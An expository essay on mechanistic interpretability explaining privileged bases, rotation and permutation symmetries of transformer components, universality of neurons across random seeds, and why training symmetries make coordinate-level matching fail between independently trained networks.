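# Privileged bases, rotational symmetry and which components of a neural network can be expected to recur

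## Networks, coordinates and what it means for a component to recur

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the outputs fit the data. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point produce networks with different weights, although they usually perform about equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. This research usually examines one trained network at a time, so how far its findings apply depends on whether a part of one network also exists in another trained independently. To look for that part, researchers first need a way to specify where it is, which depends on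 coordinates.

### Vectors and axes

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. One can picture this vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. The numbers depend on the choice of axes, or basis. For example, if an arrow in the plane has coordinates (3, 4), rotating the axes so that the first points along the arrow changes the coordinates to (5, 0) but leaves the arrow itself unchanged.

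A rotation is a turn of this kind. In any number of dimensions, a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$ performs it and preserves all lengths and angles. (The equation also allows reflections, which make little difference to what follows.) A permutation only reorders the axes, so that (3, 4) becomes (4, 3). Permutations satisfy the same equation, but $n$ axes have only $n!$ of them, whereas rotations form a continuum.

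Much of a network consists of matrix multiplication, for which no set of axes is special. An elementwise nonlinearity, however, acts on each coordinate separately, so its result depends on which axes the coordinates refer to. The simplest one, ReLU, replaces every negative coordinate with zero, so (3, −4) becomes (3, 0). GeLU, a smooth variant common in language models, multiplies each coordinate $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

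### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector $x_i$, called the residual stream, at each token position $i$. This vector begins as a learned vector for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A final matrix then converts it into a score for each possible next token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote the layers in a form that makes their structure easy to see.

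One kind of layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is an elementwise nonlinearity, the $W$s are weight matrices and the $b$s are constant vectors. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector just after $\sigma$. If $w_j$ is row $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $u_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, then neuron $j$ has activation $a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$, and the layer's output is $\sum_j a_j u_j + b_{\text{out}}$. So $w_j$ determines which inputs make the neuron active, and $u_j$ determines what the neuron then adds to the stream.

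The other kind of layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head first computes how much weight position $i$ gives to each position $j$ up to and including itself:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. (Implementations also divide the scores by a constant.) The head then adds to position $i$ the vector

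$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

In this basic design the four matrices of a head, for queries, keys, values and output, enter only through two products. The query-key map $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where the head attends, and the value-output map $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies. The heads in a layer work independently and their outputs add up. Each works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A standard transformer block applies the two kinds of layer in turn:

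$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i)$$

Real models also rescale the vector before each layer reads it, a step that Elhage and colleagues mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.

The architecture defines a network's neurons and heads. Researchers also look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. They usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, which may lie along one neuron's axis or combine many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to find such directions. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

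### Two copies of one model

The random seed is the number that fixes a network's starting weights and, often, the order of its training data. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues took five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained nine more copies of each. They changed only the seeds and kept the code, training settings and source documents the same.

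Suppose two such copies make the same predictions on every text, but neuron 17 in some layer of the first is active on medical text and nearly silent otherwise, while neuron 17 in the same layer of the second is active just after a comma. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found neurons of both kinds in replications of the language model GPT-2, as reported in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. The second copy may still have a medical neuron at another index. Swapping its neurons 17 and 905, each with its own $w_j$, $b_j$ and $u_j$, would not change what the layer computes, because the order of terms in a sum does not matter. The random starting weights also make every ordering equally likely. Looking for a counterpart to the medical neuron therefore requires searching the whole layer, and perhaps neighbouring layers too.

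The problem is worse in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's behaviour, provided one also rotates every matrix that interacts with it. Coordinate 17 in one copy of a model may then have no counterpart at any index in another, because what lies along one axis in the first copy can be spread across hundreds of axes in the second. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that the rotations relating nine copies of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model look like random draws.

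"The same predictions" is an idealisation. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured how much models' probabilities for the same texts differ. Copies of the 410-million-parameter Pythia differ by about 0.1 bits per byte of text, against 0.15 to 1.7 bits between Pythia models of different sizes. When van der Wal and colleagues gave copies the same multiple-choice questions, however, the answers agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two results are compatible, since a small shift in probability can flip a choice between two close options.

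Agreement also varies with model size and with the kind of word. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the Pythia copies through training. The copies' predictions converge during the first few hundred steps, when they reflect little more than word frequencies. They diverge as the models begin to use context, then slowly converge again from about step 2,000. Copies of the larger models regain more of the agreement they lost, while copies of the smallest finish about as far apart as they were before training. The copies agree most on frequent words and function words such as "the", and least on rare words and content words. So when a part of one small model is missing from another, the reason may be that the second model does something slightly different, rather than that it uses different coordinates.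 The trend with size suggests that this is less of a problem in larger models, though none of these comparisons between seeds goes beyond 410 million parameters.

A component recurs if it reappears in independently trained networks according to a stated matching rule, and does so more often or more closely than chance would produce. The comparison with chance is needed because a layer may have thousands of neurons, and the best match among them will look fairly good even if none really corresponds. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five possible matching criteria: what the component does, how deep in the network it sits, when in training it appears, how it connects to other components, and which region of weight space it occupies. A head's number within its layer can't be used for matching because, as Trott notes, it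 is arbitrary even between models with the same architecture and the same data.

### Four senses of universality

Researchers often say "universal" where this account says "recurrent", and they do not always mean the same thing by it. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four senses:

- Functional universality is sameness of input-output behaviour. Two language models have it if their next-token predictions are the same.
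- Algorithmic universality is sameness of the computational steps. An example would be that every transformer trained to sort strings arrives at the same sorting algorithm.
- Representational universality is similarity in the information that the activations contain. It would hold for text position if every network represented how far into the text each token stands.
- Implementation universality means that individual components perform the same specialised job in different models. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever token followed it there. Neurons that respond to French text are another.

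Two networks can match in one of these respects and differ in another. Both may sort correctly, one by repeatedly picking the smallest remaining item and the other by counting, for each item, how many are smaller. They then share a function but use different algorithms. Two networks may also both represent text position, one in a single neuron and the other across forty, so that the information recurs without the component. Even a component that recurs can have different wiring behind it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) mentions induction heads as a case where different circuits compute the same feature. Gurnee and colleagues add that each of the four is usually a matter of degree.

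Universality also depends on how the compared models differ, which may be in size, architecture, training data, optimizer or seed. Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest of these changes, and treat the similarity they find across seeds as a rough bound on the similarity to expect after larger changes.

### The universality hypothesis

The expectation that parts recur took its present form in *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. The essay made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks, the third of which was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their evidence, which the essay called anecdotal, came from image recognition. Neurons that detect curves, and neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine texture, appeared in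 four different architectures. The essay also raised a problem for any matching rule. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same pictures, so a high correlation between two neurons does not prove that they represent the same feature.

Later writers distinguish a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. In the strong form, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) puts it, the same core features and circuits arise in all networks with similar tasks, data and training techniques. In the weak form, networks share general principles but their particular parts vary. The review finds support for the weak form only. Gurnee and colleagues found that 1 to 5 per cent of GPT-2's neurons recur across seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form at the level of single neurons. Even so, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*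 (2022) notes that research on attention heads often implicitly assumes some form of universality.

How far a finding about one model applies to others depends on which form is right. Suppose a researcher shows that neuron 17 in one model detects medical text. The index 17 is specific to that model, but if neurons recur, some neuron in the next model also detects medical text. If only directions recur, the next model has a direction for medical text, and someone must find it afresh. If only behaviour recurs, the finding gives no guidance about the inside of any other model.

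The same question affects where to direct research effort. *A Toy Model of Universality* argues that if the hypothesis is true, work on small models may apply directly to the large models of interest, and that if it is false, much of that work may be wasted. Gurnee and colleagues similarly argue that where circuits differ completely between models, slow manual analysis makes less sense than automated tools that can be rerun on each new model. Olah and colleagues compare that situation to anatomy in a world where every animal species had an unrelated body plan. In the best case, they imagine a periodic table of features that researchers could consult when studying a new model. In the worst case, researchers could study only a few important models, one at a time, and would have to start over with each new release.

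## What makes a basis privileged

Swapping two neurons or rotating the residual stream changes a network's weights but not what it computes. Rotating the neurons of an MLP would change what it computes, because the MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately. Individual coordinates can therefore be meaningful for MLP neurons, while the choice of coordinates in the residual stream is arbitrary.

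### Function symmetry and the pass-through test

Write $f(\theta, x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. A function symmetry is an invertible change of weights $g$ with

$$f(g\cdot\theta,\, x) = f(\theta, x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } x.$$

This is the strictest of several definitions that Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) review in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Looser definitions require only that the loss stay the same, or that the outputs stay the same on some of the data. Combining two function symmetries, or undoing one, gives another function symmetry, so they form a mathematical group.

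Many function symmetries come from inserting a matrix at some site in the network and cancelling it further on. In an MLP layer, call the vector that enters the nonlinearity $z = W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}$. Multiplying $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{in}}$ by an invertible matrix $A$ turns $z$ into $Az$. Suppose there is an invertible matrix $B$ such that

$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

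Then applying $A$ before the nonlinearity is the same as applying $B$ after it, so replacing $W_{\text{out}}$ by $W_{\text{out}}B^{-1}$ cancels the change. If no such $B$ exists, in general no change to $W_{\text{out}}$ can compensate for $A$. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls the matrices $A$ for which such a $B$ exists the intertwiner group of $\sigma$, and computes this group for a range of activation functions.

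At a purely linear site $\sigma$ is the identity, so every invertible matrix $A$ satisfies the condition with $B = A$. Far fewer matrices satisfy it for ReLU, as an example with two neurons shows. ReLU maps $z = (1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$. Swapping the coordinates first gives $(-1, 1)$, which ReLU maps to $(0, 1)$, and swapping back gives $(1, 0)$ again. Rotating $z$ by 45° anticlockwise instead gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives $(1, -1)$ rather than $(1, 0)$, so the function has changed.

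Replacing the reverse rotation with another matrix $B$ would not work either. The inputs $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 0)$ both give $(1, 0)$ after ReLU, but if they are rotated first, ReLU gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and about $(0.71, 0.71)$. $B$ would have to send $(1, 0)$ to two different vectors, which is impossible.

### What elementwise functions allow

Godfrey and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with every elementwise nonlinearity, apart from some badly behaved cases. Suppose $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ for every $z$, and write $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ for the entries of $A$ and $B$. Differentiating coordinate $i$ of both sides with respect to $z_j$ gives

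$$\sigma'\big((Az)_i\big)\,a_{ij} = b_{ij}\,\sigma'(z_j).$$

Now suppose row $i$ of $A$ had two nonzero entries, $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ik}$. Varying $z_k$ while holding $z_j$ fixed would change $(Az)_i$, and with it the left side, because the slope of a nonlinear function is not constant. The right side would not change, so the two sides could not stay equal. So each row of $A$ has exactly one nonzero entry, and because $A$ is invertible, these entries all lie in different columns. $A$ can therefore reorder and rescale the coordinates, but it cannot mix them.

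Which rescalings pass depends on the function $\sigma$. Rescaling by $\lambda$ passes if $\sigma(\lambda z)$ is the same multiple of $\sigma(z)$ for every number $z$. With ReLU, every positive $\lambda$ passes, since $\max(0, \lambda z) = \lambda\max(0, z)$, and no negative $\lambda$ does. With tanh, an S-shaped function that older networks often used, only $1$ and $-1$ pass.

GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The condition then requires the ratio $\Phi(\lambda z)/\Phi(z)$ to be the same for every $z$. If $\lambda$ is negative, the numerator falls as $z$ grows while the denominator rises, so the ratio can't be constant. If $\lambda$ is positive, both tend to 1 for large $z$, so the ratio must be 1 everywhere, which requires $\lambda = 1$. GELU therefore allows only reordering.

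Rescaling is only roughly a symmetry of GELU, even though GELU closely resembles ReLU away from zero. Godfrey and colleagues measured the error for normally distributed inputs. Its root-mean-square size approaches $0.127\lambda$ for large $\lambda$, a little under a fifth of the typical size of the output. Modest rescalings cause smaller errors.

They also tried the theory on a small image classifier. They multiplied the input to one activation layer by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. Accuracy fell much less when the matrix was a permutation with positive scalings than when it was a random rotation, as the test predicts.

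These results give an exact definition of a basis privileged by the architecture. The architecture privileges a basis at a site when every change of coordinates it allows there maps each axis of that basis onto an axis of the same basis. For ReLU, the axes can also be recovered from the allowed changes alone, because these changes can only map an axis onto an axis, but they can map a direction between axes to infinitely many others. For example, rescaling one coordinate turns $(1, 1)$ into $(2, 1)$, $(3, 1)$ and so on.

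This recovery fails for GELU, because reordering the coordinates also leaves the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ unchanged. The axes are still special, since each output of GELU depends on exactly one coordinate. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) covers this case with a broader definition, describing a privileged basis as the directions that the structure of a function singles out. It adds that optimizers may favour directions too. The Adam optimizer is the main suspected cause of a privileged basis in the residual stream.

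### The sites of a transformer

The table shows the results of the test for the main sites in a transformer. "Folding" means multiplying the learned constants of a normalisation layer into the neighbouring weight matrices.

| Site | Changes of coordinates that preserve the function | Axes |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons after ReLU | Reordering; a positive scaling of each neuron | Privileged |
| Neurons after GELU | Reordering | Privileged |
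| Neurons of a gated MLP | Reordering; any nonzero scaling of each neuron | Privileged, with arbitrary signs |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains kept in place | Reordering; a sign flip of each coordinate | Privileged by the gains |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded | Any rotation; one common scaling | Not privileged |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains kept in place | Reordering; one sign flip of the whole vector | Privileged by the gains |
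| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains folded | Any rotation that keeps the all-ones direction on its own line; one common scaling | Not privileged, but one direction is special |
| Value vectors of a head | Any invertible matrix | Not privileged |
| Queries and keys of a head | Any invertible matrix on the queries, with a compensating one on the keys (rotary position encoding narrows the choice) | Not privileged without rotary encoding |
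| Output logits | Adding the same number to every logit | Each axis belongs to one token |

Llama-style models usually use a gated MLP, which computes $W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A neuron here is one coordinate of that product. Its gate passes through a nonlinearity, which fixes the axes, but the other factor is linear. Multiplying row $j$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ by any nonzero number and dividing column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ by the same number therefore leaves the output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) describes this rescaling for positive factors. Negative factors work equally well, so the sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary, and a search for its counterpart in another network should count a strong negative correlation as a match.

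Value vectors are a linear site. Between $W_V$ and $W_O$, a head only takes weighted averages of them, and applying a matrix before averaging gives the same result as applying it afterwards. The logits, which are the scores for each possible next token, are at the opposite extreme. Their coordinates cannot even be reordered, because coordinate 500 stands for the same token in every model that uses the same vocabulary. Adding the same number to all logits does not change the softmax output, as Zhao and colleagues note, so that shift remains free if the function in question ends with the probabilities.

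### Normalisation and the residual stream

Every layer reads the residual stream through a weight matrix, but normalisation acts on the vector first. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common kinds, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Without the gains, RMSNorm divides $x$ by a number that depends only on the length of $x$. A rotation $R$ preserves length, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rx) = R\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$ and every rotation passes the test. All layers share one stream, so the same $R$ must apply throughout the model. Under the rule given in *ARO* (2026), each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream becomes $RW$, and each matrix $W$ that reads from it becomes $WR^\top$.

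Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a 200-million-parameter language model whose RMSNorm had a single gain shared by all coordinates. They applied a random rotation to the trained model. The test loss, about 3.02, changed by much less than it varies between random seeds.

They describe the underlying freedom as allowing any full-rank linear transformation, which is too broad. A general invertible matrix stretches some directions more than others, which changes the normalisation denominator in a way that no later matrix can undo. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) makes the same objection for LayerNorm. Scaling the whole stream by a common factor is harmless, however, because normalisation divides that factor out.

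Real models usually have a separate gain for each coordinate, and these gains pick out axes. For example, gains of 2 and 1 stretch a plane horizontally. Rotating by 45° would turn this into a diagonal stretch, which no pair of gains can produce. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that with the gains left in place, only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates remain as symmetries, as long as no two coordinates have the same gains in every layer. This condition held in all five public models that Sweeney examined.

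But one can also multiply each gain into the matrix that reads the normalised vector and set the gain to 1. The resulting model computes the same function and has the same architecture, and its residual stream can be rotated freely. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) both rely on this step to align separately trained models. So for questions about the function, the folded rows of the table apply, and the residual stream has no architecturally privileged axes. Sweeney's narrower group applies when moving objects tied to the stored coordinates, such as a published list of coordinate numbers. The gains may also matter during training, when they are separate parameters.

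Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes the component of $x$ along the all-ones direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. This rules out flipping the sign of one coordinate as a symmetry. For example, subtracting the mean turns $(3, 1)$ into $(1, -1)$. Flipping the second coordinate first gives $(3, -1)$, which becomes $(2, -2)$ after subtracting the mean. Flipping back then gives $(2, 2)$, which points in a different direction from $(1, -1)$. Sweeney tried independent sign flips on GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, and the logits changed by about 106. Changes that the theory allows moved the logits by at most 0.00013 in any of seven models.

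Once the gains are folded into the weights that follow, a rotation commutes with LayerNorm if it keeps the all-ones direction on its own line. LayerNorm therefore singles out one direction, removing the component along it, and treats the remaining $d - 1$ dimensions alike. If everything that layers write to the residual stream is projected onto those dimensions, RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm.

### Nonlinear functions without axes

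RMSNorm is nonlinear and yet, without its gains, it favours no axis. So it can't be nonlinearity as such that privileges a basis. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, proposes building networks from activation functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sigma(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

which change the length of a vector and keep its direction. With tanh as $\sigma$, the vector $(1, -1)$ becomes about $(0.63, -0.63)$. Rotating by 45°, applying $f$ and rotating back gives the same answer, and this holds for every vector and every rotation. Such a layer has coordinates but no neurons in any useful sense, and Bird accordingly regards individual neurons as a by-product of choosing elementwise functions.

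An experimenter can also move the privileged axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) uses the activation function $\sum_i \tanh\big(\max(0, x\cdot b_i)\big)\,b_i$, where the experimenter chooses the unit vectors $b_i$. Rotating the $b_i$ rotates the privileged directions, even though the computer stores the vector in the same coordinates as before. The function is an experimental tool and is not proposed for practical use, but it shows that the operation determines which axes are privileged.

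### Claims about the function and claims about the coordinates

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a trained network's internal representations should specify which changes of description leave it true. They require a researcher to specify the kind of object the claim concerns (such as a direction or a subspace), the procedure that extracts the object, the statement made about it, and the group of changes under which two representations count as the same. That group must include at least the changes that the architecture already allows where the researcher reads the activations.

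Suppose a function symmetry changes the coordinates at some site, and a claim is true before the change and false after it. Both sets of weights compute the same function, so the claim must describe the parameterisation, that is, the particular weights that happen to express the function, rather than the function itself. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the same rule in work on estimating a network's uncertainty.

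According to Yao and colleagues, a claim is stronger the larger the group of changes under which it stays true. Swapping neurons 17 and 905 makes "Neuron 17 detects medical text" false, but "Some neuron in this layer detects medical text" stays true. In the residual stream, even the claim that some coordinate detects medical text fails, because a rotation can spread one coordinate over all the others. The claim that some direction tracks medical text still holds. Rotation also preserves the angles between directions, so we can make claims about angles in the residual stream, but not for value vectors, where an invertible matrix can change any angle. The dimension of a subspace stays the same under all these changes.

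Engineers sometimes shrink a model by removing the attention heads with the smallest gradients, which measure how much the loss would respond to small changes in a head's weights. Multiplying a head's query matrix by some factor and dividing its key matrix by the same factor rescales these gradients without changing any output, and Kim proves that suitable factors can rank the heads in any order. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the top three heads before and after such a change typically had only one in common. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, two versions of one classifier made identical predictions before pruning. Removing the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each left one with 95 per cent accuracy and the other with 51 per cent, although the two sets of removed heads differed in only four places.

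### Directions to add and directions to read with

Yao and colleagues also separate two uses of the word "direction". A researcher adds a steering vector $v$ to an activation $h$ to change the model's behaviour, and uses a probe $w$ to read a property off the activation by computing $w\cdot h$. A computer stores both as lists of $d$ numbers, and researchers often compare them or use one as the other.

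A steering vector $v$ and a probe $w$ respond differently to a change of coordinates. When the activation $h$ becomes $Ah$, the steering vector must become $Av$, since $Ah + Av = A(h + v)$. The probe must become $A^{-\top}w$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $A$, to keep its reading the same, since $(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah) = w\cdot h$. For example, let $v = w = (1, 1)$ and let $A$ double the first coordinate and halve the second. The steering vector becomes $(2, \tfrac12)$ and the probe becomes $(\tfrac12, 2)$, so their cosine similarity falls from 1 to about 0.47.

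After a ReLU, or in a head's value vectors, this $A$ is part of a function symmetry, so the cosine between a probe and a steering vector there depends on the choice of coordinates. This is mostly not a problem in the residual stream, because a rotation satisfies $R^{-\top} = R$, so both vectors turn together and the angle between them stays the same. Using the probe itself as a steering vector is riskier, because when the stream is scaled up by some factor, the steering vector must grow by that factor and the probe must shrink by it. Scaling therefore preserves the direction of the intervention but changes its strength.

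### Whether the rule is too strict

Yao and colleagues accept that training returns one particular set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact about a network somebody may use. But they argue that this fact is about the weights together with the procedure that produced them, and that anyone who wants to generalise it must show that it is stable across seeds and training runs.

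This seems right, and it allows for properties that the function does not fix but training reliably produces. Scale is a plausible example. A head's query and key matrices could differ in size by a factor of a million without changing the output. In the eight public models that Kim checked, however, equalising the sizes of paired matrices required scaling by factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, may be part of the reason, since the penalty is smallest when the two matrices are equally large. Godfrey and colleagues list this effect among those their theory omits. A measurement that depends on scale could therefore agree well between training runs even though under the rule it counts as a property of the parameterisation.

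The word "function" causes a different difficulty. If the two networks that sort lists with different algorithms agree on every input, then "this network sorts by counting" is not a property of the function they share. Yet they differ in mechanism, so it would be misleading to call the difference a matter of parameterisation. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem in their formal statement by considering only symmetries that act on the activations by a fixed transformation. These symmetries change the description of a computation but cannot turn one algorithm into another. On this account, the rule is best taken as a minimum requirement. Claims that fail it depend on the choice of coordinates, but passing it does not guarantee that a claim about one network's mechanism is true of another network with the same outputs.

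Following the rule often means changing a measurement while keeping the question behind it. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored attention keys that have a high cosine similarity to others. It can discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. They suggest instead measuring how much the attention scores would change, on average over the queries that occur, if one key replaced another. This quantity is the same for both sets of weights, and it more directly measures the effect of discarding a key.

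### Interpretable, sparse and important directions

A privileged axis is not necessarily interpretable. A neuron's axis is privileged whether the neuron responds only to French or to several unrelated things. Conversely, a direction in the residual stream may track French text well even though the architecture does not distinguish it from any other direction there.

There is some evidence that privilege makes interpretability more likely. Godfrey and colleagues used network dissection, which counts the units in an image classifier that respond to a single labelled concept. In a standard network with a ReLU at the point they tested, the count fell as they rotated the activations away from the neurons' axes. It did not fall in a version without that ReLU, and it rose in a third network that also had no activation function there. However, the two networks without the activation function had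 far fewer such units in any basis, and the test covered only three networks.

Sparsity is distinct from having a privileged basis. A vector is sparse in a given basis if most of its coordinates are zero, which depends on the data as well as on the axes. Neurons after a ReLU have a privileged basis even if nearly all of them are active on every input. A sparse autoencoder creates a privileged basis only in its own list of coefficients, one for each direction in its dictionary. The sparsity penalty treats each coefficient separately, so one can reorder them or flip their signs but not mix them. This gives the residual stream no privileged axes, because if one rotates the model, the dictionary rotates with it.

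Some recent work uses "privileged" to mean functionally important. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a privileged set of representations that a model can report on and reason with. For each token in the vocabulary, the method finds the direction in the residual stream that most raises the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later, averaged over many contexts. The paper calls the set of activations that combine only a few of these directions the J-space. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

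These directions outnumber the stream's dimensions, so they are not a basis. They also do not depend on the coordinate axes. Rotating the whole model by $R$ rotates each direction by $R$, and suppressing the rotated J-space would do the same damage as suppressing the original.

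## The argument from symmetry to expected recurrence

A function symmetry connects sets of weights that compute the same function, but it does not determine which of them training will produce. Training could in principle put the medical neuron at index 17 every time. To rule this out, one must show that training does not distinguish between these sets of weights either.

### The premises and the proof

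Let $\theta_0$ be a network's random starting weights, $U$ one training step, and $L$ the quantity that training reduces, which is the loss plus any penalty on the weights. Let $G$ be a group of changes to the weights, such as all the reorderings of one layer's neurons. The argument has three premises, which must hold for every $g$ in $G$:

1. The starting weights are as likely after the change as before it, so $g\theta_0$ has the same probability distribution as $\theta_0$.
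2. The training step commutes with the change, so $U(g\theta) = g\,U(\theta)$.
3. The loss and the penalty stay the same, so $L(g\theta) = L(\theta)$.

The conclusion is that the trained weights $\theta_T$ have the same distribution as $g\theta_T$. To prove it, start one run from $\theta_0$ and another from $g\theta_0$. By the second premise, the two runs still differ by exactly $g$ after one step, hence also after two steps, and so on up to step $T$. For any set $A$ of possible weights, this gives

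$$P(g\theta_T \in A) = P\big(U^T(g\theta_0) \in A\big) = P\big(U^T(\theta_0) \in A\big) = P(\theta_T \in A),$$

where $U^T$ means $T$ steps in a row. The middle equality is the first premise. Random batches of data make no difference as long as their order does not depend on the starting weights, because the proof applies to each order separately.

The third premise does not appear in the proof, but it is the usual reason why the second one holds. Gradient descent takes the step $U(\theta) = \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Differentiating $L(g\theta) = L(\theta)$ gives $\nabla L(g\theta) = g^{-\top}\nabla L(\theta)$. If $g$ is a rotation or a permutation of the weights, then $g^{-\top} = g$, and

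$$U(g\theta) = g\theta - \eta\, g\nabla L(\theta) = g\,U(\theta).$$

Rotating the residual stream qualifies because it multiplies weight matrices by a rotation, which leaves the sum of their squared entries unchanged. It therefore also rotates the full list of weights.

Several papers prove versions of this result. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) shows that a network's neurons stay exchangeable at every step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small batch of data. Reordering exchangeable neurons does not change the joint distribution of the weights. *Exchangeability in Neural Network and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* (2025) builds its proof on the same single-step property. Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) give the short proof above for reorderings in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural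 Weight Generation* and note that it works for any group that commutes with training.

### What follows for two seeds

Suppose two independent runs produce the same network up to a change $h$ in $G$. Applying any $g$ in $G$ to the second network gives an equally likely pair, so $gh$ is as likely as $h$. The change relating the two networks is therefore a uniformly random element of $G$.

If $G$ is the group of reorderings, neurons have no tendency to recur at the same index. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, a neuron's counterpart has the same index with probability 1/3,072, so on average one neuron in the layer keeps its index. But each neuron has an exact counterpart, and a search through the layer will find it.

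If $G$ is the group of rotations, searching the second network's axes for a match does not help. The direction in the second network that corresponds to axis 17 of the first is random, so its cosine with each axis has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 in a 768-dimensional stream. Individual axes should then match no better than chance, even though the two networks are identical up to a rotation.

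The runs must also be independent. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model inherit its coordinates, so neuron 17 may well have the same function in both. Piven and colleagues mention that earlier attempts to generate network weights relied on such shared coordinates, using checkpoints from a single training run to avoid the problem of reordering.

### Function symmetries that training does not respect

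The argument requires a training symmetry, but many function symmetries are not training symmetries. Consider a ReLU neuron with one input weight $w = 1$ and one output weight $u = 1$. On an input of 1, it outputs $uw = 1$. Suppose the loss rises by one unit for each unit of output, and take a gradient step of size 0.1. The gradient is $u$ for the input weight and $w$ for the output weight, so both weights fall to 0.9 and the output falls to 0.81.

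If we double $w$ and halve $u$ before the step, the output is still 1, but the gradients are 0.5 and 2. The step then gives $w = 1.95$ and $u = 0.3$, so the output is about 0.59. The two settings of the weights computed the same function before the step, but they no longer do after it.

This rescaling also changes the distribution of the starting weights. If the initialisation draws $w$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, then $2w$ has standard deviation $2s$.

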